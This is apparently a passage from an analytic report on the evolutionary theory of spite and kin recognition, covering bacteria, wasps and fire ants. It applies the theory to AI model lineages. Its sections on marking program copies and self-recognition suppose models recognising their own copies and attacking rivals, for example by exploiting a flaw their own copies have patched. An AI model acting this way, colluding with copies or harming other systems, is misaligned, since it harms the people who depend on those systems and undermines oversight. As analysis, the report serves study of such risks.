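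The scale of competition, a, is the fraction of competition that takes place within the local group. It is 0 when vacated room is open to the whole population and 1 when only members of the group can take it. In Gardner's models, an individual's fitness is its own success divided by the success of its average competitor:

fitness = own success / [a × local average + (1 − a) × global average]

Relatedness is also measured against the average competitor. Suppose that a clone makes up a fraction k of a local group and is negligibly rare elsewhere. Then a fraction ak of a member's competitors belong to its own clone, and its relatedness to the rest of the group is

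R = −ak / (1 − ak)

If a is zero, so is R, and selection does not favour harming others when doing so lowers the actor's own fitness. If all competition is local and the actor is the only member of its clone in a group of N, then k is 1/N and R is −1/(N − 1). The formula for small populations is therefore a special case of the one for local competition.

Suppose 5,000 copies fill 50 sites with 100 places each, and one lineage has 50 copies, all at the same site. It has 1% of all copies but 50% of those at its site. One of its copies destroys two rivals there and is lost in the process, leaving three places vacant.

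If only survivors at the site can fill the vacant places, the lineage has 49 of the 97 candidates and gets about 1.5 places, more than it lost. If copies from every site compete equally for them, it has 49 of 4,997 candidates and gets 0.03 places. If half of the competition is local, it gets about 0.77 places, which is a loss, and it would have to destroy three rivals to come out ahead.

We can find the exact threshold by replacing the lineage's share of the population with its average share among its competitors, which is a × 50% + (1 − a) × 1%. The table also gives the threshold for helping a random neighbour at the same site.

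| Fraction of competition that is local | Lineage's share among competitors | Harm to rivals ÷ cost must exceed | Help to a random neighbour ÷ cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 45.1% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | never favoured |

Making only a tenth of the competition local lowers the threshold for harming from 99 to about 16 but hardly changes the threshold for helping.

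### Why harming gains and helping loses

Local competition has opposite effects on the two behaviours because it determines whether a group's total output matters. Gardner explains that helpers do worse than the average member of their group but make the group as a whole more productive. Under global competition, a productive group's extra offspring can take places elsewhere, so helpers may do better than non-helpers across the population. Under local competition, the extra offspring cannot spread and only crowd one another. An individual's success then depends only on how it does compared with its neighbours, and helpers do worse than theirs.

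Attackers lower their group's output, which puts the group at a disadvantage when it has to compete with others. If competition is entirely local, this no longer matters, and an attacker can win by losing less than its neighbours. (Selecting AI models by their rank within a group has a similar effect.)

Hamilton expected limited dispersal to favour helping, since individuals who stay near their birthplace live among relatives. But they also compete with those relatives. In 1992 Taylor showed that in simple models the disadvantage of competing with relatives exactly cancels the advantage of living among them, whatever the rate of dispersal. Patel and colleagues found the same cancellation for territories.

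Taylor's result applies to help given to neighbours indiscriminately. In the example above, a copy that could recognise members of its own lineage, and helped only them, would benefit the lineage whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, at any scale of competition. Local competition therefore undermines indiscriminate helping much more than helping that depends on recognition. Recognition also matters for harming, because if the lineage's copies attacked their neighbours at random, half of the victims would be members of their own lineage.

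### When local competition protects the victims

Local competition lowers the threshold for harming only if the harming variant is more common among local competitors than in the whole population. If a lineage had half of all copies but only 1% of those at one site, the threshold there would be 1 under global competition and 99 under local competition.

Inglis and colleagues show the same effect in their model of toxin-producing bacteria, in which two random cells settle each patch. With p again for the producers' share, c for their cost and d for the harm, and with the scale of competition included, a producer's fitness relative to the average is approximately

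1 + (1 − p)[a(c + d)/2 + (1 − a)pd − c]

Under fully local competition, a is 1 and the bracket reduces to (d − c)/2. Producers then have an advantage whenever the harm exceeds the cost, however rare they are in the population. Even if only one cell in a thousand is a producer, a producer that shares a patch with a non-producer still makes up half of that patch's founders. When groups are small, chance alone can therefore make a rare variant common within a patch.

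Producers are equally fit under local and global competition when p equals (c + d)/2d, which is 55% with the same cost of 0.01 and harm of 0.1 as before. If producers make up 5% of the population, they are 0.5% less fit than average under global competition but 4.3% fitter under local competition. If they make up 90%, their advantage is 0.8% under global competition and 0.45% under local competition. Producers are then so common everywhere that they would get more of the vacated room if the whole population competed for it than if only the mixed patch did.

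Harming rivals also requires having them nearby. When a single cell founds each patch, toxin producers live only with other producers, so their toxin kills no rivals. In this version of the model, selection never favours producers, no matter how local the competition is.

### How much of the gain is the attacker's own

Local competition also increases the feedback benefit by making groups smaller. Boyd argued in 1982 that many cases of spite under local competition would really be selfishness, because the attacker benefits from the reduced competition it causes. Gardner and West replied in 2004 that the formula for negative relatedness already includes this benefit, and that the benefit does not make the act selfish. Patel and colleagues, including West, later took a position closer to Boyd's, counting the attacker's own share of the benefit as a direct gain.

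The feedback benefit to the attacker hardly matters in a large clone. At the site with 100 places, where 50 copies belong to one lineage, the attacking copy would fill about 1% of any vacant space and the other members of its lineage about 49%. Nearly all of the lineage's gain goes to copies other than the attacker, so the act can be spiteful even if one counts the feedback benefit. That benefit matters much more for an attacker with only a few relatives nearby, and most for one with none, which gets the entire gain itself.

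In a model by Lehmann and colleagues, the same behaviour changes from selfish to spiteful as more individuals migrate. The model has infinitely many local groups, each with N adults. Every adult produces many young, and a fraction m of them move to another group. The young then attack companions born in a different group, which lowers the survival chances of both attacker and victim. N of the survivors in each group grow up to replace the adults.

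Lehmann and colleagues treat all the young of one parent as a single actor. If their attacks cost their own parent C and cost parents from other groups D, harming spreads when

D/C > N × [1 − (1 − m)²] / (1 − m)²

The term (1 − m)² is the chance that two siblings both stay at home. It enters the condition because an attack benefits the family only if the attacker and the sibling that takes the vacated place are in the same group. For the parent itself to end up with more surviving offspring, D/C must be larger by a further N − 1. Between the two thresholds the behaviour spreads although the parent loses by it, which makes it spite. With five adults in each group, the formulas give these values:

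| Young that migrate | Harm ÷ cost needed for harming to spread | Harm ÷ cost needed for the parent to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 15 | 19 |

Lehmann and colleagues plot a case in which the harm is about 6.7 times the cost. Harming is then selfish if fewer than about 19% of the young migrate, spiteful between 19% and about 35%, and not favoured above that. Harming spreads less easily in larger groups. With 50 adults instead of five, the harm must be ten times as large relative to the cost, which at 10% migration means nearly 12 times the cost.

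The thresholds at low migration warrant some caution because the model treats C and D as fixed, regardless of how many immigrants a group receives. When only 5% of the young migrate, there are few outsiders to attack, so a low threshold need not lead to much fighting.

### Costs larger than the harm

Selection can favour attackers that lose more than their victims do if the attackers' neighbours are likely enough to carry the variant. Krupp and Maciejewski built a second model to find out when neighbours are that likely to carry it.

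In this model, each island has room for ten breeders. Individuals interact in pairs, then those with wings leave for a random island, and a tenth of them die on the way. Krupp and Maciejewski compare 15 conditions, which differ in what the actor knows about whether it will leave, whether its partner will leave, and whether its partner is kin. In only one condition, the actor evolves to accept a greater loss than it inflicts on its partner. In that condition, the actor knows that both will stay on the island and that its partner is not kin.

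The other conditions fail because the freed space goes to the wrong individuals. If the actor is about to leave, its sacrifice makes room for strangers on another island. Harming a victim that is about to leave likewise reduces competition wherever it would have landed. If the partner might be kin, some of the harm falls on carriers of the variant.

Even in the favourable condition, selection favours large sacrifices to harm others only if very few individuals disperse. If 10% disperse, Krupp and Maciejewski's formulas imply that two individuals born on the same island share the variant with a probability of about 0.32, and that selection favours losing up to 0.41 units to inflict one additional unit of harm. The limit is 0.93 units at 5% dispersal and about 5 units at 1%. Krupp and Maciejewski also assume that the actor loses more with each additional unit of harm, so that its total loss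 rises with the square of the harm. Then the actor's total loss exceeds the total harm only if fewer than about 2.5% of individuals disperse.

They conclude that the conditions for such extreme behaviour are probably rare, and that sexual reproduction would make them even rarer by making neighbours less similar. In their model, spite depends on members of a species not mixing, because only then do the attacker's relatives take over the vacated space. They therefore disagree with Hamilton, who expected spite in dwindling species whose members mix freely.

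### Populations that are still spreading

All of these models assume a full habitat, where the young can grow up only if others don't. In a population spreading into empty territory, individuals at the edge can find room without taking it from anyone, and a group that damages itself expands more slowly.

Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, compared two types of yeast. One type released an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, where neighbours can use it, and the other did not. In shaken liquid, the non-producers outcompeted the producers. In colonies growing outwards on a plate, the two types separated into sectors, and the producers' sectors advanced faster and spread sideways into those of the non-producers.

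A supplement to the paper extends this reasoning to spite. Each new settlement at the edge of an expanding population starts with only a few individuals, so a spiteful variant may take over the edge by chance even though it loses within every mixed group. Its later success depends on the shape of the habitat.

Suppose the habitat is a narrow, effectively one-dimensional strip, and that in a wholly spiteful group, suffering harm lowers growth by 40% of the normal rate and inflicting it lowers growth by another 10%. A population advances at a speed proportional to the square root of its growth rate, so the spiteful edge moves at √0.5, or about 71%, of the normal speed. Peaceful individuals behind it can advance only by replacing the spiteful ones. Their growth advantage within mixed groups is just the 10% that spiteful individuals lose by inflicting harm, so they advance at √0.1, or about 32%,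 of the normal speed. They never catch up with the edge, and the spiteful variant keeps gaining ground.

In two dimensions, the spiteful stretch of the edge has peaceful stretches on either side, which advance at full speed and can close in front of it. Van Dyken and colleagues therefore expect two-dimensional expansion to select against both spite and selfish harm. They have much less evidence for this than for their main result, because the yeast experiment tested cooperation, not spite, and they leave a full study of the effect to future work.

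The argument also assumes that spiteful individuals harm everyone in their group, including one another, and this mutual harm causes most of the slowdown. If they spared one another and bore only the 10% penalty for being spiteful, an edge made up entirely of spiteful individuals would advance at √0.9, or about 95%, of the normal speed. If the penalty applied only when they attacked, the edge would not slow down until it met a rival.

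## Recognising who belongs to a rival lineage

Spiteful behaviour spreads only if its victims are less likely than average to carry the gene for it. If carriers make up a fraction p of the population, an attacker that never hits a carrier has a relatedness of −p/(1 − p) to its victims, and one that picks victims at random has a relatedness of zero. Most real attackers probably fall between these values because they sometimes mistake a relative for a rival.

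### How much error spite can survive

Let e be the fraction of the total harm that falls on carriers of the attacker's own variant. The average victim then shares the variant with chance e, while the population average is still p, so

R = (e − p) / (1 − p)

When e reaches p, relatedness is zero and spite is impossible. Below that point, the total harm per unit of cost must exceed (1 − p)/(p − e). For a variant with a 30% share, errors have the following effect:

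| Harm that falls on carriers | Relatedness to the average victim | Harm ÷ cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.43 | 2.3 |
| 10% | −0.29 | 3.5 |
| 20% | −0.14 | 7 |
| 25% | −0.07 | 14 |
| 30% | 0 | never favoured |

A lineage that attacks its rivals can lose share if it mistakes a few of its own copies for rivals. Suppose it has 300 of 1,000 copies, and ten of them die while destroying 30 others. If all 30 are rivals, the lineage's share rises from 30% to 30.2% (290 of 960). If three of the 30 are its own, its share falls to 29.9% (287 of 960).

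The value of e depends on whom the attackers meet as well as on how good their judgement is. Suppose they attack a fraction h of the rivals they meet and a fraction m of the carriers. Then

e = pm / [pm + (1 − p)h]

The share of victims who are carriers is below p whenever m is below h, so relatedness is negative if the attacker is at all more likely to attack rivals than carriers. At p = 0.3, the harm must be 2.75 times the cost if the attacker judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time, and nine times the cost if it is right only 60% of the time. Sparing rivals by mistake also raises this threshold if the attacker sometimes hits carriers, because carriers then make up more of its victims. If the first attacker still hit 10% of the carriers it met but only 30% of the rivals, the harm would have to be four times the cost instead of 2.75. Attacks on carriers also become more frequent as the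 variant spreads. When carriers make up 90% of the population, even the attacker that is right 90% of the time inflicts half of its harm on other carriers.

### Kin cues, places and green beards

Animals can recognise relatives by learned cues, such as the smell of the nest they grew up in, or by comparing a stranger's inherited smell with their own, which the biologist Richard Dawkins called the armpit effect. The comparison works because close relatives resemble one another across much of the genome, usually including the gene behind the behaviour.

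An individual can also use location to tell rivals from kin, which takes less effort. If clones grow in separate patches, an individual that damages whatever lies beyond its own patch will mostly harm other clones. This rule stops working once the clones mix.

A greenbeard doesn't depend on family at all. In 1964 Hamilton imagined a gene, or a tightly linked set of genes, that gives its carriers a visible marker, makes them notice the marker in others, and makes them favour those who have it. Dawkins later used a green beard as his example of the marker. Gardner and West distinguish four types, according to whether carriers help or harm and whether they adjust their behaviour to the individual they meet (facultative) or behave the same way towards everyone (obligate). They give at least one natural example of each:

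| Type | What carriers do | Effect ÷ cost must exceed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facultative helping | Help only other carriers | 1 | Slime mould cells that stick to one another and leave non-carriers out |
| Obligate helping | Help everyone, but only carriers can use the help | 1/p | Bacteria that make a plant produce food only they can digest |
| Facultative harming | Attack only non-carriers | (1 − p)/p | Fire ant workers that kill queens without the gene |
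| Obligate harming | Harm everyone, but carriers are immune | 1/p | Bacteria that release toxins against their own species |

These thresholds apply to large, well-mixed populations. Gardner and West also calculate when a very rare greenbeard can spread in a population of many large patches with little migration between them. If M migrants arrive in each patch per generation, facultative harming spreads when the harm is more than 1 + 2M times the cost, and obligate harming spreads when it is more than 2 + 2M times the cost. With one migrant per patch per generation, the thresholds are three and four times the cost. In this model, patches help a rare harming variant spread only if its harm is directed rather than indiscriminate.

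### Harm that needs no perception

An obligate harmer doesn't have to recognise anyone. A bacterium releases its toxin into its surroundings, where it reaches both relatives and rivals. The relatives survive because they make a substance that disables the toxin. The immunity gene lies close to the toxin gene, so descendants nearly always inherit both or neither. The toxin therefore kills only cells that lack the immunity gene, and these almost always lack the toxin gene too. This keeps e close to zero even though the attacker has no information about its victims.

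*Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, has a similar effect through a different mechanism. Only mothers pass it on, through their eggs. In infected males, the bacteria alter the sperm so that the offspring die unless the egg is also infected, so uninfected females that mate with these males lose offspring.

### Cheats and common markers

Greenbeards are vulnerable to falsebeards, individuals that keep the marker but drop the behaviour. When the behaviour is releasing a toxin, a falsebeard is a cell that keeps the immunity but no longer makes the toxin. Suppose 300 of 1,000 copies carry a marker that protects them from attack, but only 200 of those 300 attack, and the other 100 are falsebeards. One attacker dies while destroying five rivals. The attackers' share rises from 20% to 20.02%, and the falsebeards' share rises from 10% to 10.06%. In proportion to their numbers, the falsebeards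 gain six times as much. If the attacker had destroyed only three rivals, the attackers' share would have fallen while the falsebeards' share still rose.

Gardner and West show that selection favours falsebeards over true greenbeards whatever their share of the population. A greenbeard is therefore safe only as long as mutation and recombination can't easily separate the marker from the behaviour. Gardner and West think the two are more likely to stay linked in microbes, where the path from gene to trait is short, and they doubt that greenbeards matter much in people. Cheats can smile and laugh too, for example, although some theories of human cooperation assume that cooperative people do so more.

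Markers can also fail by becoming too common. Suppose 80% of a population has one smell, 20% has another, and everyone attacks anyone who smells different. In random encounters, those with the rare smell meet an attacker 80% of the time, and those with the common smell only 20%. The common smell therefore spreads until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes anyone. In kin recognition generally, using a marker tends to destroy the variety that makes it useful, a problem known as Crozier's paradox. Mutation can counteract this by supplying new markers.

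### What could mark a copy of a program

It isn't obvious what a marker should identify in software. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that identify with their weights, their model family, their goal, their preferences or a single running instance. All but the last allow a model to have several selves at once. A model that identified only with its instance would have no reason to count an identical copy as its own kind.

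Identical weights are the nearest equivalent to a clone's shared genome. A program can compute a short digital fingerprint from a file of weights, and changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. But a copy that communicates over a network receives only the sender's message, not its weights. A fingerprint test would also classify a copy as unrelated after even a little extra training.

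Cryptographic credentials would solve part of the problem. A copy could sign its messages with a secret key, and others could check the signature without knowing the key. The signature proves only that the sender has the key, so a rival that stole it would be a falsebeard. Records of which model descends from which could identify retrained copies, but others would have to trust whoever keeps the records.

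The style of a model's output can indicate its lineage without such arrangements. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a system that attributes text to a model family by comparing how likely each family would be to produce it. They intend it to work for future versions of a family too. The system can also help identify which model another was trained to imitate, or "distilled" from. But a distilled model can resemble its source without inheriting any of its weights, which is a weakness of style as a marker of descent.

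There is some evidence that language models follow labels over true family when the two disagree. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games in which they had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. The agents that came to agree with one another grouped by family only when they could see family labels. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the groups followed the false ones. In one set of exclusion games, the groups matched the false labels at 0.58 and the true families at 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match.

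Each model in these games could predict messages from its own family slightly better than those from other families, whatever the labels said. The agents could have used this to recognise their own family, but it had little effect on whose votes they adopted, so a false label was enough to pass as a member. However, the agents had nothing to lose by trusting the labels, and they might check them more carefully if a mistake could harm them.

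Software could also harm rivals without recognising them, much as bacteria do. If all of a lineage's copies had a patch for a security flaw, an attack that exploited the flaw would damage only copies without the patch. But rivals could copy the patch without the attack, so the patch and the attack would probably be less tightly linked than neighbouring genes are.

### Whether language models recognise their own text

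Early experiments disagreed about whether language models can recognise their own outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Panickssery and colleagues' finding that models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of others with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models picked the answer they judged best.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, about 100 and 500 words. Each model then judged every text twice, first saying whether it had written the text and then choosing the author from a list of all ten. On the first task, the models were right 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". On the second task, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%.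 For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

This kind of accuracy is a poor guide to whether spite could work. A model that always answers "no" rejects its own texts as often as it rejects others', so m equals h and its relatedness to its victims is zero, even though it scores 90%. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen were close to this, almost never identifying a text as their own, while GLM identified nearly half of the texts as its own, mostly wrongly.

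In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement about whether models can recognise their own text to differences in test design. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. In some tests, a model judged a single text, and in others it chose between its own text and another model's. The texts were either quoted or presented as the model's own earlier replies. Models generally did better when choosing between two texts and when the texts were quoted.

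Models also tended to claim whichever text they judged better as their own. They recognised their own writing almost perfectly against much weaker models and did worse than chance against stronger ones. This preference doesn't fully explain the results, because when St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally capable author, 21 of 23 model configurations still came out above chance in the easiest format. But a lineage that relied on this kind of recognition would make the most harmful mistakes, sparing its strongest rivals and attacking copies of itself whose work looked poor.

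When St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own text in one format, the models generally improved in other formats too. Current models' failures to recognise their own text are therefore weak evidence about what future models will be able to do, particularly if developers reward recognition or selection favours it.

Models may also contain information about authorship that they don't use in their answers. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and one another's responses to the same 20 prompts. Each model predicted the next word with more certainty when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and grew with model size. It was also absent in base models, which have been trained to predict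 text but not yet to act as assistants.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 models represent their own messages differently from other text, but treats this as separate from the ability to recognise them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can use a model's internal activity to separate its summaries from human ones. G. and Lindsey found that the mechanism models use to report whether someone else has written part of their reply is different from the one behind the change in certainty. An internal signal therefore can't direct an attack unless something connects it to what the model does.

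### The family and the variant

Most of these experiments test whether an AI can recognise its own model or family. Spite requires recognising carriers of the variant that causes the harm, and they may be a smaller or larger group than the model or family.

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the model family that wrote a response. Models were best at identifying their own family. They identified models released before their training data ended 33.8% of the time, but later ones only 14.9% of the time. An attacker only has to recognise that a new rival isn't one of its own, so it may not need to name the rival's family. But Choi and colleagues did not test whether models could tell different versions of their own family apart, and St. Amand and colleagues left open whether "self" should mean one instance or a whole family.

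*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model's self-recognition can track neither its weights nor its variant. The experiment tested one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on about 30 one-sentence news summaries in each condition. The model labelled its ordinary summaries as its own with a probability of 85–88%, and human ones with a probability near zero. The figure was 89% for summaries the same weights had produced in the persona of a librarian, but 5% for those produced in the persona of a pirate. The model also labelled summaries by its base model, which has different weights, as its own. G. concludes that the model recognises the assistant character rather than itself in any wider sense.

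If an attacker with a 30% share judged others this way and correctly identified every rival, mistaking 15% of its own copies for rivals would raise the threshold from 2.3 to 2.9. If all its copies wrote like pirates and it mistook 95% of them for rivals, the threshold would be about 66. An instruction to write differently could therefore almost remove the negative relatedness without changing any weights.

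A marker can also be too broad. If a little extra training makes only some of a family's copies attack rivals, the other copies may still write in the same style. Attackers that identify rivals by writing style will spare these copies, which therefore benefit in the same way as falsebeards.

A marker that is too narrow causes a different problem. In a population of 1,000, two families of 300 copies each might carry the same harming variant. The threshold is only 0.67 if they spare each other. If each family recognised only its own members and attacked everyone else at random, three in seven of its victims would be carriers. The threshold would then be 2.33, the same as if the other family had never carried the variant.

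## Evidence from bacteria, insects and people

To show that a harmful act is spiteful, a biologist has to rule out that the actor later recovers what it lost. This is very hard with most animals because, as Foster and colleagues point out, behaviour that looks mutually harmful may bring the actor offspring after a delay. The best candidates are therefore actors that cannot reproduce afterwards, such as sterile insects and bacteria that burst when they release a toxin. If their behaviour spreads, it must benefit others that carry the same genetic variant.

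### Bacteria that burst

Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of bacteriocins. *The Weak Shall Inherit* (Majeed, Lampert and colleagues, 2013) reports that these toxins kill closely related strains by opening pores in their membranes or breaking down their RNA or DNA.

Some bacteriocins, called tailocins, resemble the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. *Genomic diversification and tailocin-mediated competition in animal-associated Xenorhabdus bacteria* (Kauffman, Awori and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Fibres at the base of the particle attach to a matching molecule on the surface of a target cell. A sheath then contracts and drives a spike through the cell's membrane. The producing cell can release as many as 600 particles by making enzymes that burst its own envelope. This kills the cell, so it can't receive any of the feedback benefit.

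It is less certain that cells die to release smaller toxins. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, makes bacteriocins called pyocins. Inglis and colleagues note that only a few cells in a population burst at any one time, and that it isn't clear whether cells must burst to release the soluble pyocins they studied. But even a producer that survived would gain almost nothing for itself. In a test tube with a million cells, it would fill about a millionth of any space the toxin freed.

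### Relatedness and competition in test tubes

Gardner and colleagues predicted in 2004 that bacteriocin production peaks at intermediate relatedness. Inglis and colleagues tested this prediction, and the effect of local competition, in experiments published in 2011.

The experiment used three strains of *P. aeruginosa*. One produced a toxin called pyocin S2, another was sensitive to it, and the third was a mutant of the producer that was still immune to the toxin but no longer made it. The mutant was necessary because the producer and the sensitive strain also differed in other genes. When each strain grew alone, the sensitive strain outgrew the producer but not the mutant, so making the toxin reduced the producer's growth. When the producer and the sensitive strain shared a tube in equal numbers, the producer had a very large advantage. The sensitive strain and the mutant grew about equally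 well together, so the producer's advantage came mainly from its toxin.

Inglis and colleagues then mixed producers and sensitive cells at starting shares from 0.1% to 99%, with six tubes for each share, and counted the survivors after 96 hours. Producers did best when they started at 50%. They could also invade from 1%, but at 0.1% the toxin killed too few competitors to offset the burden of making it. If the harm rises in proportion to the number of producers, the 1/p threshold implies that a toxin that benefits producers at 1% harms competitors more than 100 times as much as it harms the producers. A potent toxin can therefore overcome much of the disadvantage of being rare, even in a well-mixed tube.

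The main experiment varied relatedness and the scale of competition separately. Each population consisted of six tubes and began with equal numbers of producers and sensitive cells. For high relatedness, each tube received a single clone, with producers in three tubes and sensitive cells in the other three. For intermediate relatedness, every tube received both.

After ten hours of growth, the experimenters chose bacteria to start the next set of tubes. To make competition global, they pooled all six tubes and picked colonies at random, so a tube with more growth contributed more. To make it local, they grew colonies from each tube on a separate plate, then picked plates at random, which removed any advantage of being in a productive tube. They repeated this for five transfers and ran the experiment six times.

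| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| **One clone per tube** | The sensitive strain took over every population | No significant change from 50% |
| **Both strains in every tube** | Producers gained | Producers gained |

Relatedness had a clearer effect than the type of competition (p < 0.0001). When producers never met sensitive cells, making the toxin slowed their growth without killing any competitors, and under global competition they were eliminated. When they shared tubes with sensitive cells, they gained under both types of competition.

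Producers also did better on average when competition was local (p < 0.015), which Inglis and colleagues present as the first empirical support for the idea that local competition favours spite. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between local and global competition tended to be larger in the tubes with one clone, where the toxin had no victims. There, local competition helped producers only by sparing them the consequences of growing slowly. The statistical test could not establish whether the effect differed between the two kinds of tube. The researchers' model also predicts that the scale of competition matters little when producers start at about half the population, so an experiment with rarer producers would have been a stronger test.

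An earlier experiment makes it unlikely that these conditions favour any strain that gives up growth to make something. In 2004 Griffin, West and Buckling had used almost the same design to study molecules that gather iron for neighbouring cells. Strains that made these molecules did best with high relatedness and global competition, and worst with intermediate relatedness and local competition. Real strains often make both toxins and iron-gathering molecules. In *Spite versus cheats*, Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) point out that the conditions that favour toxins can also favour cheats, which use their neighbours' iron-gathering molecules without making any. A toxin producer in an infection may therefore compete with these cheats as well as with strains sensitive to its toxin.

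### Infected caterpillars

The 2004 theory also predicted that hosts would suffer least when bacteria fought one another most. *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Gardner and colleagues, 2009) tested this in wax moth caterpillars. Toxin producers had their greatest growth advantage over sensitive bacteria when they made up an intermediate share of the infection. At those shares, the bacteria also grew most slowly overall and harmed the caterpillars least, as predicted.

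*Interference competition and parasite virulence* (2004) reports a related result for caterpillars infected with more than one strain. When each strain could kill the other, both persisted and fewer caterpillars died than in single-strain infections. When only one could kill the other, it eliminated its competitor, and as many caterpillars died as if it had infected them alone.

These results show that the toxins harm other bacteria enough to affect the host. They are weaker evidence of why the toxins evolved, because any weapon that kills many bacteria could make an infection milder, including one that benefits the individual cell using it.

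### *Xenorhabdus* in the wild

Experimenters set the relatedness within laboratory populations. Studying *Xenorhabdus* shows whether bacteria meet conditions suitable for spite in nature. These bacteria live inside tiny worms that infect insects. The bacteria help kill the insect and grow on its body, and the worms feed on the bacteria before carrying some of them to new hosts.

Kauffman and colleagues explain that different strains are likely to meet because, in most of these worm species, a male and a female must infect the same insect, and each worm carries its own, largely clonal bacteria. An insect can therefore contain a few clones competing for a limited supply of food, which is close to what the theory of spite requires.

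*Bacteriocin-mediated interactions within and between coexisting species* (Hawlena, Bashey and Lively, 2012) reports a survey of bacteria from a hillside. Colonies of the same species collected only a few metres apart differed genetically, and some inhibited each other's growth. Colonies from the same soil sample were always genetically similar and never inhibited each other. As expected, then, the toxins spare a strain's nearest relatives and can kill the strains it would encounter after moving a short distance.

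Dispersal, or movement between places, has two opposing effects on selection for these toxins. It brings bacteria into contact with victims, but also spreads competition over a wider area, so more of the benefit goes to strangers. Inglis and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment on *Xenorhabdus* by Vigneux and colleagues, who found more toxin activity with high dispersal than with low. In that experiment, at least, access to victims seems to have mattered more than keeping competition local.

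Kauffman and colleagues identified genes that determine which strains get killed. Six strains of one species differed in which of the others they could kill. Deleting the gene for the tailocin's main tail fibre from two strains stopped them from killing, and putting in a working gene either restored the original pattern of killing or changed it. In a second species, they ran 3,249 tests on strains from one region and linked broad differences in killing to genes in the same part of the genome.

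The researchers used a drug that damages DNA to make the bacteria release their tailocins, so the tests show which strains can kill which others, but not how often cells burst inside an insect. But earlier work found that one strain does release tailocins naturally in dead insects, where they kill competing bacteria and help the strain's own worms to dominate.

Tailocin producers may be immune because their surfaces lack the molecule that the fibres attach to. If so, a rival could become immune by changing its surface, without acquiring the weapon or the burden of producing it. The rival would then be a falsebeard, and the weapon would become less useful as such rivals spread.

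### Wasp soldiers

The soldier larvae of the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* are the best-known animal example. The wasp lays its eggs in a moth's egg, and its young develop as the caterpillar grows. According to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, a single wasp egg can produce more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals. Most become normal wasps, and the rest become soldiers with large mandibles.

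The soldiers get no direct benefit from their attacks because they are sterile and leave no offspring to use the food saved. Their clonemates can use it instead. Gardner told *Science News* journalist Milius that even suicidal spite could be worthwhile for a sterile female that managed to "take out enough of her enemies with her".

In 2004, Giron, Dunn and colleagues tested whether the soldiers attack whenever food is short, regardless of who the competitors are. They reported that the soldiers' aggression depended on kinship and not on competition for resources, as expected if selection favoured the attacks because they spare relatives.

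A later experiment found instead that soldiers were more aggressive towards closer relatives. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, placed single soldiers in dishes with developing tissue from a brood of the opposite sex. They varied relatedness by mating females from a strain collected in Georgia with males from either the same strain or a laboratory strain from South Carolina. They watched each soldier for an hour and recorded whether it bit the tissue.

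In 244 trials, soldiers of both sexes were more likely to attack the more closely related tissue (p < 0.001). Females were more aggressive than males. In another 63 trials that paired soldiers of opposite sexes, none attacked.

The result does not refute the claim that soldiers are spiteful towards other broods, because every target was genetically equivalent to a brother or sister. The experiment tested whether soldiers distinguish closer siblings from more distant ones, not siblings from strangers. The experimenters also had to use soldiers that emerge late, which mainly fight other species, whereas those that emerge earlier mainly attack their own species and may be better at recognising kin. Still, the result was in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction, and their explanations for it are speculative.

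Some field evidence suggests that soldiers eliminate rival broods. Dunn and colleagues cite a study in which all-female broods very rarely had more than one mother. All-male broods were more likely to have several, and male soldiers in North America are less aggressive than females. This fits the idea that female soldiers kill other mothers' offspring before they can develop. This sex difference may not apply everywhere, since *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* reports that males of that strain fight too.

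Female soldiers also kill their own brothers, which is harder to classify. A mother often lays one male and one female egg in the same host, and the resulting wasps commonly mate with each other. A few males can fertilise many sisters, so additional males mainly use up food. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male larvae* (2019) presents a model in which both sexes do best when very few males survive. In this model, which agrees well with field data, soldiers should kill about 94–98% of the males.

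The dead males leave no offspring, but their surviving clonemates carry the same genes and have more food and more females to mate with. If the model is right, the killing benefits the male clone as well as the female one, which would make it a poor example of conflict between lineages. Attacks on the broods of other mothers are a much clearer example, because the victims' clones get no such benefit.

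### Fire ants that kill queens

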